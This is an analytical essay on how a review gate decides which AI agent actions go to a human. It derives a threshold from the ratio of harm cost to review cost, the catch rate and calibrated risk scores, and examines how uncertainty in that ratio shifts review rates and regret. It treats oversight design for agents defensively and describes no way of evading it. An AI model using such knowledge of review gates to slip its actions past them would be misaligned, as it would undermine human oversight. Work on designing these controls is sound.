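# How much human review of AI agent actions depends on the uncertain cost of harm

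## How a cost ratio decides which actions a human sees

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or paying bills. Some of these actions do damage, not all of which can be undone. The usual precaution is human review, in which a person approves or blocks an action before it takes effect. But review takes time, and an agent that waits for approval at every step saves its reviewer little work. Anyone who deploys an agent therefore has to decide which of its actions a person will see.

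Typically, the agent proposes an action, such as deleting a folder, and a second component, which may be a set of fixed rules or another language model, gives that action a risk score. A gate compares the score with a review threshold and either runs the action at once or holds it until a person answers. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built such a gate for coding agents. Turan observes that frameworks for building agents include a way to pause actions, but developers usually rely on intuition to decide when to use it.

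Under decision theory, a human should review an action when the harm the review is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the review. Applying this rule requires an estimate of the ratio between the cost of a harm and the cost of a review, and reasonable people's estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred. How much this disagreement matters depends on the form of the rule.

### Deriving the threshold

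Let an action's risk, p, be the probability that it causes harm if it runs without review. Let H be the cost of that harm and c the cost of one review. Human reviewers make mistakes, so let the catch rate, e, be the probability that a reviewer stops a harmful action they review.

If the gate runs the action, the expected cost is pH. If the gate sends the action to a person, the review costs c for certain, and there remains a chance that the action is harmful and the reviewer approves it anyway. The expected cost is then c + (1 − e)pH. Review is the cheaper choice when

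c + (1 − e)pH < pH.

Subtracting (1 − e)pH from both sides leaves c < epH: the cost of the review must be less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Dividing by eH gives p > c/(eH). With k = H/c for the cost ratio, the review threshold is

t = 1/(ek).

Suppose a harm costs 100 times as much as a review. If reviewers catch every harmful action they see, the gate should hold every action with more than a 1 in 100 risk of harm. If they catch only half, each review prevents half as much harm on average, so the threshold rises to 1 in 50. Once ek, the catch rate times the cost ratio, falls to 1 or below, no action is worth reviewing, even one certain to cause harm.

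The derivation assumes that reviewers never block a harmless action and that H, c and e are the same for every action. When they differ, each action has its own threshold, and the riskiest action is not always the one that most deserves a person's time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), a paper on checking the outputs of language models, argues that review priority should depend on how likely the output is to be wrong, whether intervention can help, how large the impact would be and what the review costs. These correspond closely to p, e, H and c. Differences in H also explain a common recommendation, made in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), that automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review high-impact or irreversible ones. An action that is easy to roll back has a small H and hence a high threshold.

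### Where the rule comes from

The rule is much older than AI agents. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated the machine reading of printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. Worn type and electrical noise made some characters hard to identify, and Chow allowed the machine to reject a character instead of guessing. The optimal system minimised expected risk, given weights that its designer had assigned beforehand to the consequences of each decision. Chow also considered fixing the rejection rate and minimising the remaining errors, which requires no cost ratio.

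Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then derived the optimum rejection rule and a general relation between error and rejection rates. The more recent *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates the cost-based rule that a classifier should abstain when the expected risk of predicting exceeds the cost of abstaining. If "abstain" means "ask a person", the expected risk is pH and the cost of abstaining is c, so the threshold for p is 1/k, which matches the formula above with a perfect reviewer.

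Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, put the problem in a more general form. Elkan starts from a cost matrix, a table with one cost for each combination of decision and true state, and chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost. One consequence is that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. For an agent's action, the matrix looks like this:

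| | Action is harmless | Action would cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Run it | 0 | H |
| Review it | c | c + (1 − e)H |

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, state the comparison that follows from Elkan's theory. Applied to agent actions, a review adds c to the cost of a harmless action and reduces the cost of a harmful one by eH − c. Review therefore lowers expected cost when (1 − p)c is less than p(eH − c), which simplifies to c < epH, as before.

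Elkan observes that multiplying every entry in the matrix by the same positive number changes no decision, so the costs can be in dollars, euros or minutes. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold depends only on the ratio k. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from inconsistent baselines, and gives the example of a well-known dataset on German bank loans. In its cost matrix, turning away a good customer has a cost but turning away a bad one does not, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The equivalent mistake here would be to assign no cost to a review that catches something. The reviewer spends the same minute whether or not the review catches anything, so c appears in both cells of the bottom row.

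Several papers from 2026 apply the rule to current AI systems. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) comes closest to the formula above and explicitly allows for reviewer error. Lonkar considers a field that software has read from an invoice or bank statement. The field is correct with probability q, an error costs L, and an error remains after review with probability r. Review has the lower expected loss if and only if q < 1 − r − c/L. Substituting 1 − p for q, H for L and (1 − e)p for r turns this condition into epH > c. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), reviewers can turn a correct decision into a false alarm as well as miss errors. These false alarms add to the expected loss from review and so raise the threshold.

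### What the risk score has to mean

The formula gives the threshold as a probability, but a gate has only a score for each action. The score can be used as a probability if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often harm occurs. Among actions with a calibrated score of 1%, about one in a hundred would cause harm if they all ran unreviewed.

Many scores are not probabilities of harm. The scorer in Turan's gate assigns whole numbers from 0 to 100, but a score of 10 does not mean a 10% chance of harm. Such scores can still rank actions correctly. Even then, as Yu and colleagues point out, a gate that compares a miscalibrated score with a threshold derived from costs can review the wrong share of cases. One remedy is to adjust the scores to match recorded outcomes. Another, which Ling and Sheng describe, is to try different cut-offs on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total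 cost. The second remedy needs the scores only to rank cases well, but it still requires knowing the costs.

Calibration matters more as the cost ratio grows. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that if a model's estimate of its chance of being right is off by a constant amount, its effective threshold moves by that same amount. If a scorer puts every risk half a percentage point too low, review with a 25% threshold in effect starts at 25.5%, which hardly matters, but with a 0.01% threshold it starts at 0.51%, about fifty times the intended level.

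Small risks are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most q, an auditor needs roughly 3/q independent cases with no errors. That is about 300 cases for a rate of 1% and about 30,000 for a rate of 0.01%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lonkar and Lijo, 2026) uses this result.

The risk score should not depend on the costs. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code change with a 20% chance of failing. If the organisation decides that approving a bad change is ten times worse than rejecting a good one, it should lower its threshold but keep the 20% estimate, because the evidence has not changed. A language model that both estimates the risk and makes the decision does not reliably keep the two separate. Separating them lets people who disagree about the cost ratio k share one set of risk scores.

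### One review, two prices for the harm

Suppose a reviewer who costs $60 an hour spends one minute on each review, so c is $1, and catches every harmful action. Two people in the same company have to agree on a threshold. One puts the cost of a harmful action at $100, the other at $10,000. Their cost ratios are therefore 100 and 10,000, and their thresholds are 1% and 0.01%. The agent proposes three actions.

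| Risk of the action | Expected harm if H is $100 | Expected harm if H is $10,000 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $500 | Both would review it |
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $10 | Only the second would review it |
| 0.001% | $0.001 | $0.10 | Both would run it |

The two prices differ by a factor of 100, but they lead to the same decision for the first and last actions. At either price, the action with a 5% risk is worth a dollar of human review and the one with a 0.001% risk is not. The prices lead to different decisions only for actions with risks between 0.01% and 1%.

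Two people can agree on an action's risk and still disagree about whether a human should review it. Suppose reviewing a thousand actions, each with a 0.1% risk of harm, costs $1,000 and prevents one harm on average. The reviews are well worth the money to someone who thinks the harm would cost $10,000, but not to someone who thinks it would cost $100. Better risk scores would not settle the disagreement, because both people already accept the 0.1% figure.

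The table would change little if reviewers missed some harmful actions. At the lower cost of harm, reviewing the action with a 5% chance of harm is worthwhile as long as reviewers catch more than one harmful action in five. At the higher cost, reviewing the action with a 0.1% chance is worthwhile as long as they catch more than one in ten.

### Why the ratio is hard to settle

An organisation can estimate most of the quantities in the formula from its own operations, but the cost of a harm is harder to estimate. Records of past outcomes can help it estimate p, and timesheets give at least a first estimate of c. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests estimating e by slipping known-bad outputs into the stream of approvals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

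Many harms have no market price. An agent may send a patient's records to the wrong address or delete the only copy of someone's research notes. Elkan notes that costs need not be monetary and can be wasted time or the severity of an illness. But k is a ratio, so the harm and the review must be measured in the same unit, and there is no agreed way to convert a breach of privacy into minutes of a reviewer's time. Lonkar advises using monetary estimates only where the evidence supports them, and otherwise reporting severity classes and how often events occur. This is sensible for reporting, but it doesn't produce a threshold, because a category like "severe" can't be divided by the dollar cost of a review.

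Where the damage is mostly work that someone has to redo, both costs can be measured in minutes. Lijo gives an example where an error in an AI-written draft takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, but 600 to put right if it slips through. Checking then saves time if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5 divided by 590). Lijo declines to recommend a standard cost for an error, arguing that a wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide are not equally costly and that any default would be arbitrary. Lijo instead reports the cost at which the decision would flip, and leaves readers to judge whether an error would cost them more or less than that.

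A second difficulty is that H is an average, which rare disasters can dominate. If 999 out of every 1,000 harmful actions cost $100 to clean up and the remaining one costs $10 million, the average is about $10,100. A company with 200 past incidents on file has a more than 80% chance of never having seen a $10 million one, in which case the average in its records would be $100. The two people in the example above could thus be looking at the same agent and the same files, with one using the recorded average and the other allowing for rare disasters that the files are too short to include.

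The harm from one action can also depend on whether the company reviews the others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models errors that spread through later unreviewed actions. In that model, the expected harm per unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that run unreviewed, so a company can't look up a single value of H before choosing a review policy.

The cost of a review also varies. A person can judge a one-line command in ten seconds, but a change that touches many parts of a program might take an hour. At $60 an hour, those reviews cost about $0.17 and $60. With harms between $100 and $10,000, the cost ratio ranges from less than 2 to 60,000. (The hour-long review presumably catches more, so c and e are not independent.) *Queue & AI* (2026) adds to the hourly wage a congestion cost for the other tasks that wait while a reviewer is busy, so the same review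 costs more when more tasks are waiting.

### The ratios that studies assume

Researchers have mostly handled this problem by assuming a ratio. Chow assigned his weights in advance, and Ling and Sheng remark that work on cost-sensitive learning usually takes the cost matrix as given. Recent studies of when a machine should defer also assume a ratio. One of them, *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026), examines robots that either act on their own prediction or switch to a safer fallback. The thresholds below assume perfect review.

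| Study | Decision | Cost ratio | Threshold | Origin of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | A language model acts on its own prediction or escalates | 4 in prompts; 2 to 50 in training | 25%; 50% to 2% | Assumed |
| Turan | A gate runs a coding agent's action or escalates | 50 for the most dangerous actions | 2% | Described as a chosen value |
| Yu and colleagues | A forecast of river water too warm for salmon stands or goes to an expert | 100; sweep from 1 to 500 | 1%; 100% to 0.2% | Described as illustrative |
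| Gaus and colleagues | A robot acts or falls back | Sweep from 0.5 to 20 | No deferral at the low end; 5% at the high end | Left to the practitioner |
| Lijo | A worker checks an AI-written draft or does not | 120 (600 minutes against 5) | 0.85% | Illustrative |

Kudum and colleagues assume ratios of 10 and 20 between the cost of approving a bad code change and the cost of rejecting a good one, and their calculation doesn't include human review. The robots in Gaus and colleagues' work defer to a fallback that need not be a person. Only part of the table therefore concerns the cost of human review.

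None of these ratios was measured. This may not matter much for comparing methods, since a study can fix the ratio or vary it and check whether its conclusions hold. The ratios are less useful to a company that has to set a threshold. The highest ratio in the table is 500, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.2%. A company that puts the cost of a harm at $10,000 and the cost of a review at $1 needs a threshold of 0.01%, which is twenty times lower.

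## How far the review rate moves when the ratio changes

The two colleagues who put the cost of a harm at $100 and at $10,000 disagree only about whether to review actions with risks between 0.01% and 1%. If the agent takes almost no such actions, the review rate is about the same with either figure. If most of its actions fall in that range, people review only a few of the agent's actions at $100 but nearly all of them at $10,000.

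### Counting the actions between two thresholds

The review rate, R, is the share of all actions that the gate sends to a person. Under the cost-based rule it equals the share of actions whose risk exceeds t = 1/(ek). Suppose the cost ratio rises from k₁ to k₂, so that the threshold falls from t₁ = 1/(ek₁) to t₂ = 1/(ek₂). Only the actions with risks in between switch from running to waiting, and therefore

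R(k₂) − R(k₁) = the share of actions with risks between t₂ and t₁.

This is exact for any distribution of risk. It also lets a company find out how much a dispute over k matters before settling it, by counting the past actions in its log whose calibrated risk scores fall between the two thresholds. Medical statisticians have a standard graph for the same count, the predictiveness curve, which plots each patient's risk in order from lowest to highest. A horizontal line at the treatment threshold crosses the curve where the high-risk patients begin.

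For small changes in k the count turns into a formula. Let f be the density of risk, so that a narrow strip of risks of width w around p holds a share f(p)w of all actions. When k rises by 1%, the threshold falls by about 1% of itself. In general, a small change d(ln k) in the logarithm of the ratio lowers the threshold by t × d(ln k), and the strip that this uncovers holds a share f(t) × t × d(ln k) of the actions. Hence

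dR/d(ln k) = t f(t).

The quantity t f(t) is the density of log-risk at the threshold. It is the height at t of a smooth histogram of the agent's actions, with risk on a logarithmic axis. If that height is 0.07 per unit of natural logarithm, a 10% rise in the ratio adds about 0.7 percentage points to the review rate.

The logarithmic axis matters when harms are rare, because on an ordinary axis from 0 to 1, every threshold for a ratio above 100 sits in the leftmost hundredth. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) also plots forecast performance against the logarithm of a threshold, because earthquake probabilities are so low. Its threshold is the cost of a precaution, such as an evacuation, divided by the precaution's benefit per earthquake.

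Every action has some risk, so the area under the whole histogram is 1. If the review rate is very sensitive to k over one range of ratios, it must therefore be insensitive over others.

The same arithmetic applies to errors in the risk scores. If a scorer reports twice the true risk of every action, the gate holds an action when 2p > 1/(ek), or p > 1/(2ek), so doubling the scores has the same effect as doubling the ratio. Two estimates of an action's risk lead to different decisions only if the threshold falls between them. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for merging two assessments of the same question. For assessments of 0.3 and 0.8, averaging gives 0.55 and the rule for independent events gives 0.86. Both exceed a threshold of 0.5, so they lead to the same decision.

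### Five shapes of risk

The shape of that histogram determines how much a hundredfold disagreement about the ratio moves the review rate. The table compares review rates at ratios of 100 and 10,000 for five simple shapes, assuming reviewers catch every harmful action they see.

| Distribution of risk | Review rate at k = 100 | Review rate at k = 10,000 | Reviewers' workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 99% | 99.99% | 1.01 times as large |
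| Even on a log scale from one in a million to 1 (running example) | 33% | 67% | 2 times as large |
| Lognormal, median 0.0001, spread of one factor of ten | 2.3% | 50% | 22 times as large |
| Power-law tail, exponent ½, from one in a million | 1% | 10% | 10 times as large |
| Two clusters, 5% of actions near a risk of 10% and 95% near one in a million | 5% | 5% | Unchanged |

With a uniform distribution, the review rate is 1 − 1/k. Only 1% of actions have a risk below 1%, so lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% raises the review rate only from 99% to 99.99%. A uniform distribution is a natural starting point for experiments in which people judge which of two lights is brighter, but a poor one for deployed software, because it implies that the agent would cause harm with half its actions on average.

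The running example spreads risks evenly on a logarithmic scale, so an action is as likely to have a risk between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between 10% and 100%. The range covers six factors of ten, each with a sixth of the actions. The review rate is log₁₀(k)/6, so a tenfold rise in k always adds 16.7 percentage points and a doubling adds 5. The histogram has the same height everywhere, A = 1/ln(1,000,000) = 0.0724. This makes the example convenient for calculation, because an error in k by a given factor has the same effect whatever the true ratio is.

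The agent in the running example is also dangerous, with an average risk of 7.2% per action. For a more realistic agent, nine-tenths of the steps might be harmless and only the rest would resemble the running example. Its review rates would then be 3.3% and 6.7%, a tenth of those in the table, but the workload would still double between the two ratios.

In the lognormal case, the logarithm of risk follows a bell curve, and about two-thirds of actions have risks between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The effect of a tenfold rise in k then depends heavily on the starting point. Raising k from 10 to 100 adds about 2 percentage points to the review rate. The next tenfold rise adds 14 and the one after that adds 34, because the threshold moves toward the middle of the curve, where more actions lie. Tenfold uncertainty about k therefore matters much more to a company deciding between 1,000 and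 10,000 than to one with the same agent deciding between 10 and 100.

With a power-law tail, the share of actions riskier than x is proportional to x^(−a). (This curve and the lognormal both put a small share of actions above a risk of 1, which count here as certain to do harm.) Each tenfold rise in the ratio multiplies the number of reviews by 10^a, until the threshold reaches the smallest risk and a person reviews every action. At a = ½, as in the table, a hundredfold rise in the ratio means ten times as many reviews. At a = 1, the workload grows in proportion to the ratio, so the same rise takes reviews from 0.01% of actions to 1%. That is an increase of less than one percentage point, but the company would need a hundred times as many reviewer hours.

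The two clusters might come from an agent that mostly reads files and occasionally deletes something. Every threshold between the clusters gives the same review rate, so the same 5% of actions go to a person at any ratio from just over 10 to just under a million. The colleagues' figures of $100 and $10,000 therefore lead to the same review rate. Once the ratio reaches a million, the threshold drops to the lower cluster and the review rate jumps to 100%.

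Hospital data show such a step on a small scale. *Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency* (Gleiss, 2025) uses records of 578 Covid-19 patients to predict death in hospital after the fourth day. When fever on admission is the only predictor, the predicted risk is 18.0% for patients who had a fever and 10.7% for those who did not. A threshold below 10.7% therefore selects everyone, one between the two figures selects the 55% who had a fever, and one above 18.0% selects no one.

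### The scorer helps to make the shape

When Gleiss uses age instead of fever to predict deaths in the same patients, the steps in the curve disappear. About 19% of patients have a risk above 30%, 36% are above the average of 14.7%, and half are above 8%. The curve differs only because the score uses different information. A marker with no information would give every patient the average risk, and the curve would be flat.

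The review rate therefore depends on how the calibrated scores are distributed, which an agent's developers can change by improving the scorer. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* makes a similar point about tests for inherited disease, where adding genes to the prediction may raise the share of people above a fixed risk threshold. Calibrated scores must average to the overall frequency of harm, so a better scorer can only spread them further apart around that average.

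Spreading out the risk scores can either narrow or widen the gap in review rates that a disagreement about k produces. The lognormal agent's average risk is about 0.14%. A scorer that can't distinguish between its actions would give each one that score, and the gate would send none to human review at a ratio of 100 and all of them at 10,000. A perfect scorer narrows this gap to the 48 percentage points in the table. In the running example, the average risk is 7.2%, so with the same kind of uninformative scorer, the gate would send every action to review at either ratio. Better scores create a gap of 33 points there, but they are still worth having because they lower the total cost at both ratios.

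### A threshold that doctors actually moved

People in medicine have argued over how high a patient's risk should be before doctors recommend statins, which lower cholesterol. American guidelines have recommended them to patients whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or similar event is at least 7.5%. A newer set of risk equations, PREVENT, produces lower scores than the old ones, so some doctors have proposed a lower threshold. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) applied both sets of equations to 36,430 patients at one medical centre, none of whom were taking statins.

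With PREVENT, 2,079 patients, or 5.7%, reached the 7.5% threshold. Lowering the threshold to 3% would raise the number to about 12,200, or 33%. Multiplying the cost ratio by 2.5 would lower the threshold by this much and make almost six times as many people eligible. In the running example, the same change would add less than 7 percentage points, compared with nearly 28 here. The increase is larger here because many patients have risks between 3% and 7.5%, the range under debate.

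Changing the equations had as large an effect as changing the threshold. The patients' average risk was 5.6% under the old equations and 2.8% under PREVENT. With the threshold fixed at 7.5%, the eligible share fell from 26% to 5.7%. Replacing the component that scores an agent's actions could change a company's review rate by this much, even if the cost ratio stayed the same.

The total also hides large differences between groups. Based on the percentages Wright and colleagues report, lowering the threshold from 7.5% to 3% would make about 9 times as many women eligible, and about 40 times as many patients in their forties. Hardly any patients in their forties have a risk of 7.5% or more, but many have a risk just above 3%. An agent's payments, file edits and messages are likely to have different risk distributions too, so the same change in k could leave the number of payments reviewed unchanged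 but flag more messages than reviewers can handle.

The same threshold also produces different review rates in different populations. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* applies the framework that American cardiologists adopted in 2026, which combines PREVENT with a 5% threshold, to a different cohort and finds that 50.4% would be advised to take statins. Among the patients studied by Wright and colleagues, only a third would be advised to take them even at a lower threshold of 3%.

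### When every action carries the same risk

The most extreme sensitivity arises when all actions have the same risk, or when the scorer cannot tell them apart. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* works through this case. Let a be the share of actions that run without review, c the cost of a review and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, which equals pH in the notation used here. If errors do not spread, the cost per action is

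c(1 − a) + ha.

This cost is a straight line in a, so it is always lowest at one end. The company should review everything if h exceeds c and nothing otherwise. Since h/c equals pk, the review rate jumps from 0 to 100% when k passes 1/p. If every action has a risk of 0.1%, the jump comes at a ratio of 1,000, so the colleagues with ratios of 100 and 10,000 disagree about every action.

The book's allowance for spreading errors softens the jump. The harm term becomes ha(1 + βa), where β measures how strongly errors propagate. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives the best level of autonomy,

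a* = (c − h)/(2βh),

whenever this lies between 0 and 1. The book illustrates the formula with β = 1.5. It reports that 8% of actions should run unreviewed when h is 0.8 of the review cost, which is correct, and 78% when h is a third of it, which is not. A third gives 67%. The figure of 78% belongs to a harm of 0.30 times the review cost, so "a third" may simply be loose rounding, but the slip shows how steep the curve is. A change in h/c from 0.30 to 0.33 moves the share of reviewed actions from 22% to 33%.

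The review rate rises from zero to 100% between h/c = 1/(1 + 2β) and h/c = 1, which is a fourfold change in the ratio when β = 1.5. For the transition to span a factor of 100, β would have to be 49.5, meaning that an action in a fully autonomous system does about fifty times as much harm as an isolated one. The paper describes its model as conceptual and does not estimate β for any real deployment. Even with moderate propagation, though, two people whose ratios differ a hundredfold can choose opposite extremes. If all actions have a risk of 0.1%, the person with a ratio of 100 would review nothing and the person with a ratio of 10,000 would review everything.

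### What a wrong ratio costs

A large change in the review rate can add little cost. The relevant measure is regret, the extra cost per action of using the chosen threshold instead of the best one for the true ratio k, in units of one review's cost. With perfect reviewers, reviewing an action costs 1, and running it without review has an expected cost of kp, where p is the action's risk. Each action that the two thresholds treat differently therefore adds the difference between kp and 1, and all other actions add nothing.

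An action right at the best threshold has kp = 1, so it makes no difference whether a person sees it, and for actions close to the threshold it makes very little. This is why small errors are cheap. Suppose the ratio in use is off by a small amount δ on the natural-log scale. The misrouted actions lie within a distance δ of the threshold on that scale, they have a density of t f(t), and the cost of misrouting each is roughly its own log distance from the threshold. Adding these costs up gives

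regret ≈ ½ × t f(t) × δ².

The review rate changes in proportion to the error in the ratio, but the regret grows with the square of that error. In the running example, using a ratio 10% too high sends about 69 more actions in every 10,000 to a person. The harm those reviews prevent offsets most of the added review burden, leaving a regret equivalent to about 3 reviews.

*Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) derives a formula of the same form for the reverse problem, in which the probability estimate is off and the thresholds vary from user to user. Sharma also shows that the formula fails if many users share exactly the same threshold, because the loss from a small error then grows in proportion to the error rather than to its square. For an agent, the equivalent is a large block of actions with identical risk. A small error in k causes no loss as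 long as the true and chosen thresholds are on the same side of the block, but if they fall on opposite sides, the company misroutes the whole block.

Decision theorists have long known that moderate errors reduce the payoff only slightly. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (v. Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) remarks that researchers had rediscovered this "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". They were dismayed because they paid their subjects for good decisions and found that bad ones earned nearly as much. In one example, a subject earns a cent for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and all probabilities are equally likely. The best cut-off is one half, but any cut-off between a quarter and three quarters loses at most about 8% of the best possible earnings.

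v. Winterfeldt and Edwards add that the loss is smaller still if most probabilities lie either very close to the best cut-off or far from it. Mistakes about close cases are cheap, and nobody makes mistakes about distant ones. This needs a qualification for very small errors, which become more costly when cases bunch at the cut-off, because more of them end up on the wrong side.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take a stricter position. They prove that only one threshold minimises expected cost and conclude that any deviation from it creates avoidable cost. The two positions are compatible because the avoidable cost can be tiny. The best threshold is also unique only if some actions have risks arbitrarily close to it. If the risks fall into two separate clusters, every threshold between them is equally good.

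The reassuring 1973 example covers cut-offs that differ by a factor of three. Over a factor of a hundred, the squared formula breaks down.

### Too high and too low

For the running example the regret has an exact form. If the gate uses a threshold t when the true ratio is k,

regret = A(kt − 1 − ln kt), with A = 0.0724.

When the threshold is too high, A(kt − 1) is the added harm from actions that are no longer reviewed, and A ln kt is the saving on reviews. When it is too low, both terms are negative, so harm falls and spending on reviews rises. The formula holds for any threshold within the range of risks, from one in a million to 1.

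| Size of the error in k | Regret if the ratio used is too high | Regret if it is too low | Squared approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Factor of 10 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Factor of 100 | 0.26 | 6.8 | 0.77 |

An error of a factor of two in the ratio costs about the same in either direction. At a factor of ten, underestimating the ratio costs nearly five times as much as overestimating it, and at a factor of a hundred, it costs 26 times as much.

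The ratio can be wrong by several-fold even when nobody chose it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how accurate a prediction had to be before language models acted on it more often than they escalated. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two small OpenAI models. Acting at those thresholds makes sense if an error costs about 2 times as much as an escalation for GPT-5-mini and about 11 times as much for GPT-5-nano. A developer who let the model decide when to escalate, then switched from one model to the other, would change the implied ratio by a factor of five. In the running example, a fivefold error in the ratio adds 0.06 review costs per action if the ratio is too high and 0.19 if it is too low.

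The figures are easier to judge in money. Let the agent from the running example take 1,000 actions, with reviews at $1 each.

| Threshold | Reviews | Expected misses | Total cost if a harm costs $100 | Total cost if a harm costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 333 | 0.72 | $406 | $7,570 |
| 0.01% | 667 | 0.007 | $667 | $738 |

If a harm actually costs $100, the cautious colleague's threshold wastes $262. If it actually costs $10,000, the other colleague's threshold wastes more than $6,800. The second loss is larger because a missing review can cost as much as the harm itself, while an unnecessary review wastes at most the price of the review.

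To compare any two candidate ratios, a company needs two numbers from its scored log, the share S of actions between the two thresholds and their average risk m. Call the lower ratio k and the higher one K. The loss from using K when k is true is S(1 − km), because each of these actions gets a review worth only km on average. The loss from using k when K is true is S(Km − 1). The shape of the distribution affects these losses only through S and m. The next table applies these formulas to ratios of 100 and 10,000.

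| Distribution of risk | Share of actions in dispute | Their average risk | Regret from using 10,000 when 100 is true | Regret from using 100 when 10,000 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.99% | 0.51% | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| Running example | 33% | 0.21% | 0.26 | 6.8 |
| Lognormal | 48% | 0.11% | 0.42 | 4.8 |
| Power-law tail, exponent ½ | 9% | 0.10% | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Two clusters | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
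| Every action at 0.1% | 100% | 0.10% | 0.90 | 9.0 |

The change in the review rate can be a poor guide to the cost of choosing the wrong ratio. In the uniform case, the rate moves by less than one percentage point, yet the wrong ratio can add 49% to the total cost of running the agent. This is because the few actions whose review depends on the ratio have an average risk of about 0.5%, and a harm costs as much as 10,000 reviews. The lognormal agent's review rate moves almost fifty times as far, but the regret from too low a ratio is only ten times as large.

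In every row with any regret, too low a ratio causes at least ten times as much regret as too high a one. This is why a rule such as minimax regret, which keeps the largest possible regret small, leans towards more review. But too low a ratio is the worse mistake only if Km − 1 exceeds 1 − km, that is, if m is greater than 2/(k + K), where k and K are the low and high ratios and m is the average risk of the disputed actions. For ratios of 100 and 10,000, the dividing line is an average risk of about 0.02%, and below it too high a ratio is the worse mistake. Suppose the disputed actions cluster just above the lower threshold, with an average risk of 0.015%. If the true ratio is 10,000, leaving them unreviewed wastes half a review cost on each. If it is 100, reviewing them wastes nearly a whole review cost on each.

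## The view that the average ratio should be used

If a company can't tell whether a harm costs $100 or $10,000, it can give each figure a probability and set its review threshold for the average. This is the standard approach in Bayesian decision theory, which assigns probabilities to unknowns and chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. The approach is easy to follow once the company knows which quantity to average, but averaging the wrong one can move the threshold by a factor of 25.

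### Why only the averages matter

Let R(t) be the review rate at threshold t, and M(t) the expected number of misses per action. With perfect reviewers, the cost per action is

cR(t) + HM(t).

Neither R(t) nor M(t) depends on what a review or a harm costs. If c and H are uncertain, the expected cost is therefore E[c]R(t) + E[H]M(t), where E stands for the probability-weighted average. This is the formula for known costs with the averages filled in, so the best threshold is

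t = E[c]/E[H].

The spread of the estimates does not affect the threshold. Someone who is certain that a harm costs $5,050 should use the same threshold as someone who thinks $100 and $10,000 are equally likely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive their threshold from known costs of labour and error, but by the same argument their result also holds when those costs are averages.

The table gives the expected cost of 1,000 actions by the agent in the running example if the two colleagues' figures are equally likely to be right and each review costs $1.

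| Method | Threshold | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use the lower cost of harm | 1% | $3,988 |
| Average the two thresholds | 0.505% | $2,228 |
| Take the geometric mean of the two ratios | 0.1% | $865 |
| Average the two costs of harm | 0.0198% | $689 |
| Use the higher cost of harm | 0.01% | $703 |

Averaging the two thresholds costs more than three times as much as averaging the two costs of harm, even though it looks like a fair compromise. The best threshold is close to the cautious colleague's, because too low a ratio wastes much more than too high a ratio. The average cost of harm already takes this asymmetry into account. In setting out the Bayesian rule, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) notes that maximising expected payoff and minimising expected regret lead to the same choice when there is a single prior (one probability distribution over the unknowns).

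The derivation allows H and c to be correlated, but not with the risk p. Suppose an action is equally likely to carry a 0.19% risk of a $1,900 harm or a 0.01% risk of a $100 harm. Multiplying the average risk of 0.1% by the average harm of $1,000 gives an expected harm of $1, but the true figure is $1.81, because the larger harm comes with the larger risk. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* reports that costs and probabilities are generally not independent, and that the cases with known costs are not representative of all cases. A company's incident file is also unrepresentative, since it contains only the harms that got past review and that somebody noticed.

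### The case for averaging when little is known

The economist Christopher Sims defended expected cost under much deeper uncertainty. Central banks do not know which model of the economy is right, and some economists had proposed that they plan for the least favourable set of probabilities. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Sims objected that this worst-case rule violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if one option is better whether or not some event happens, it is better before anyone knows whether it will. A person who applies the rule afresh to each choice can also accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

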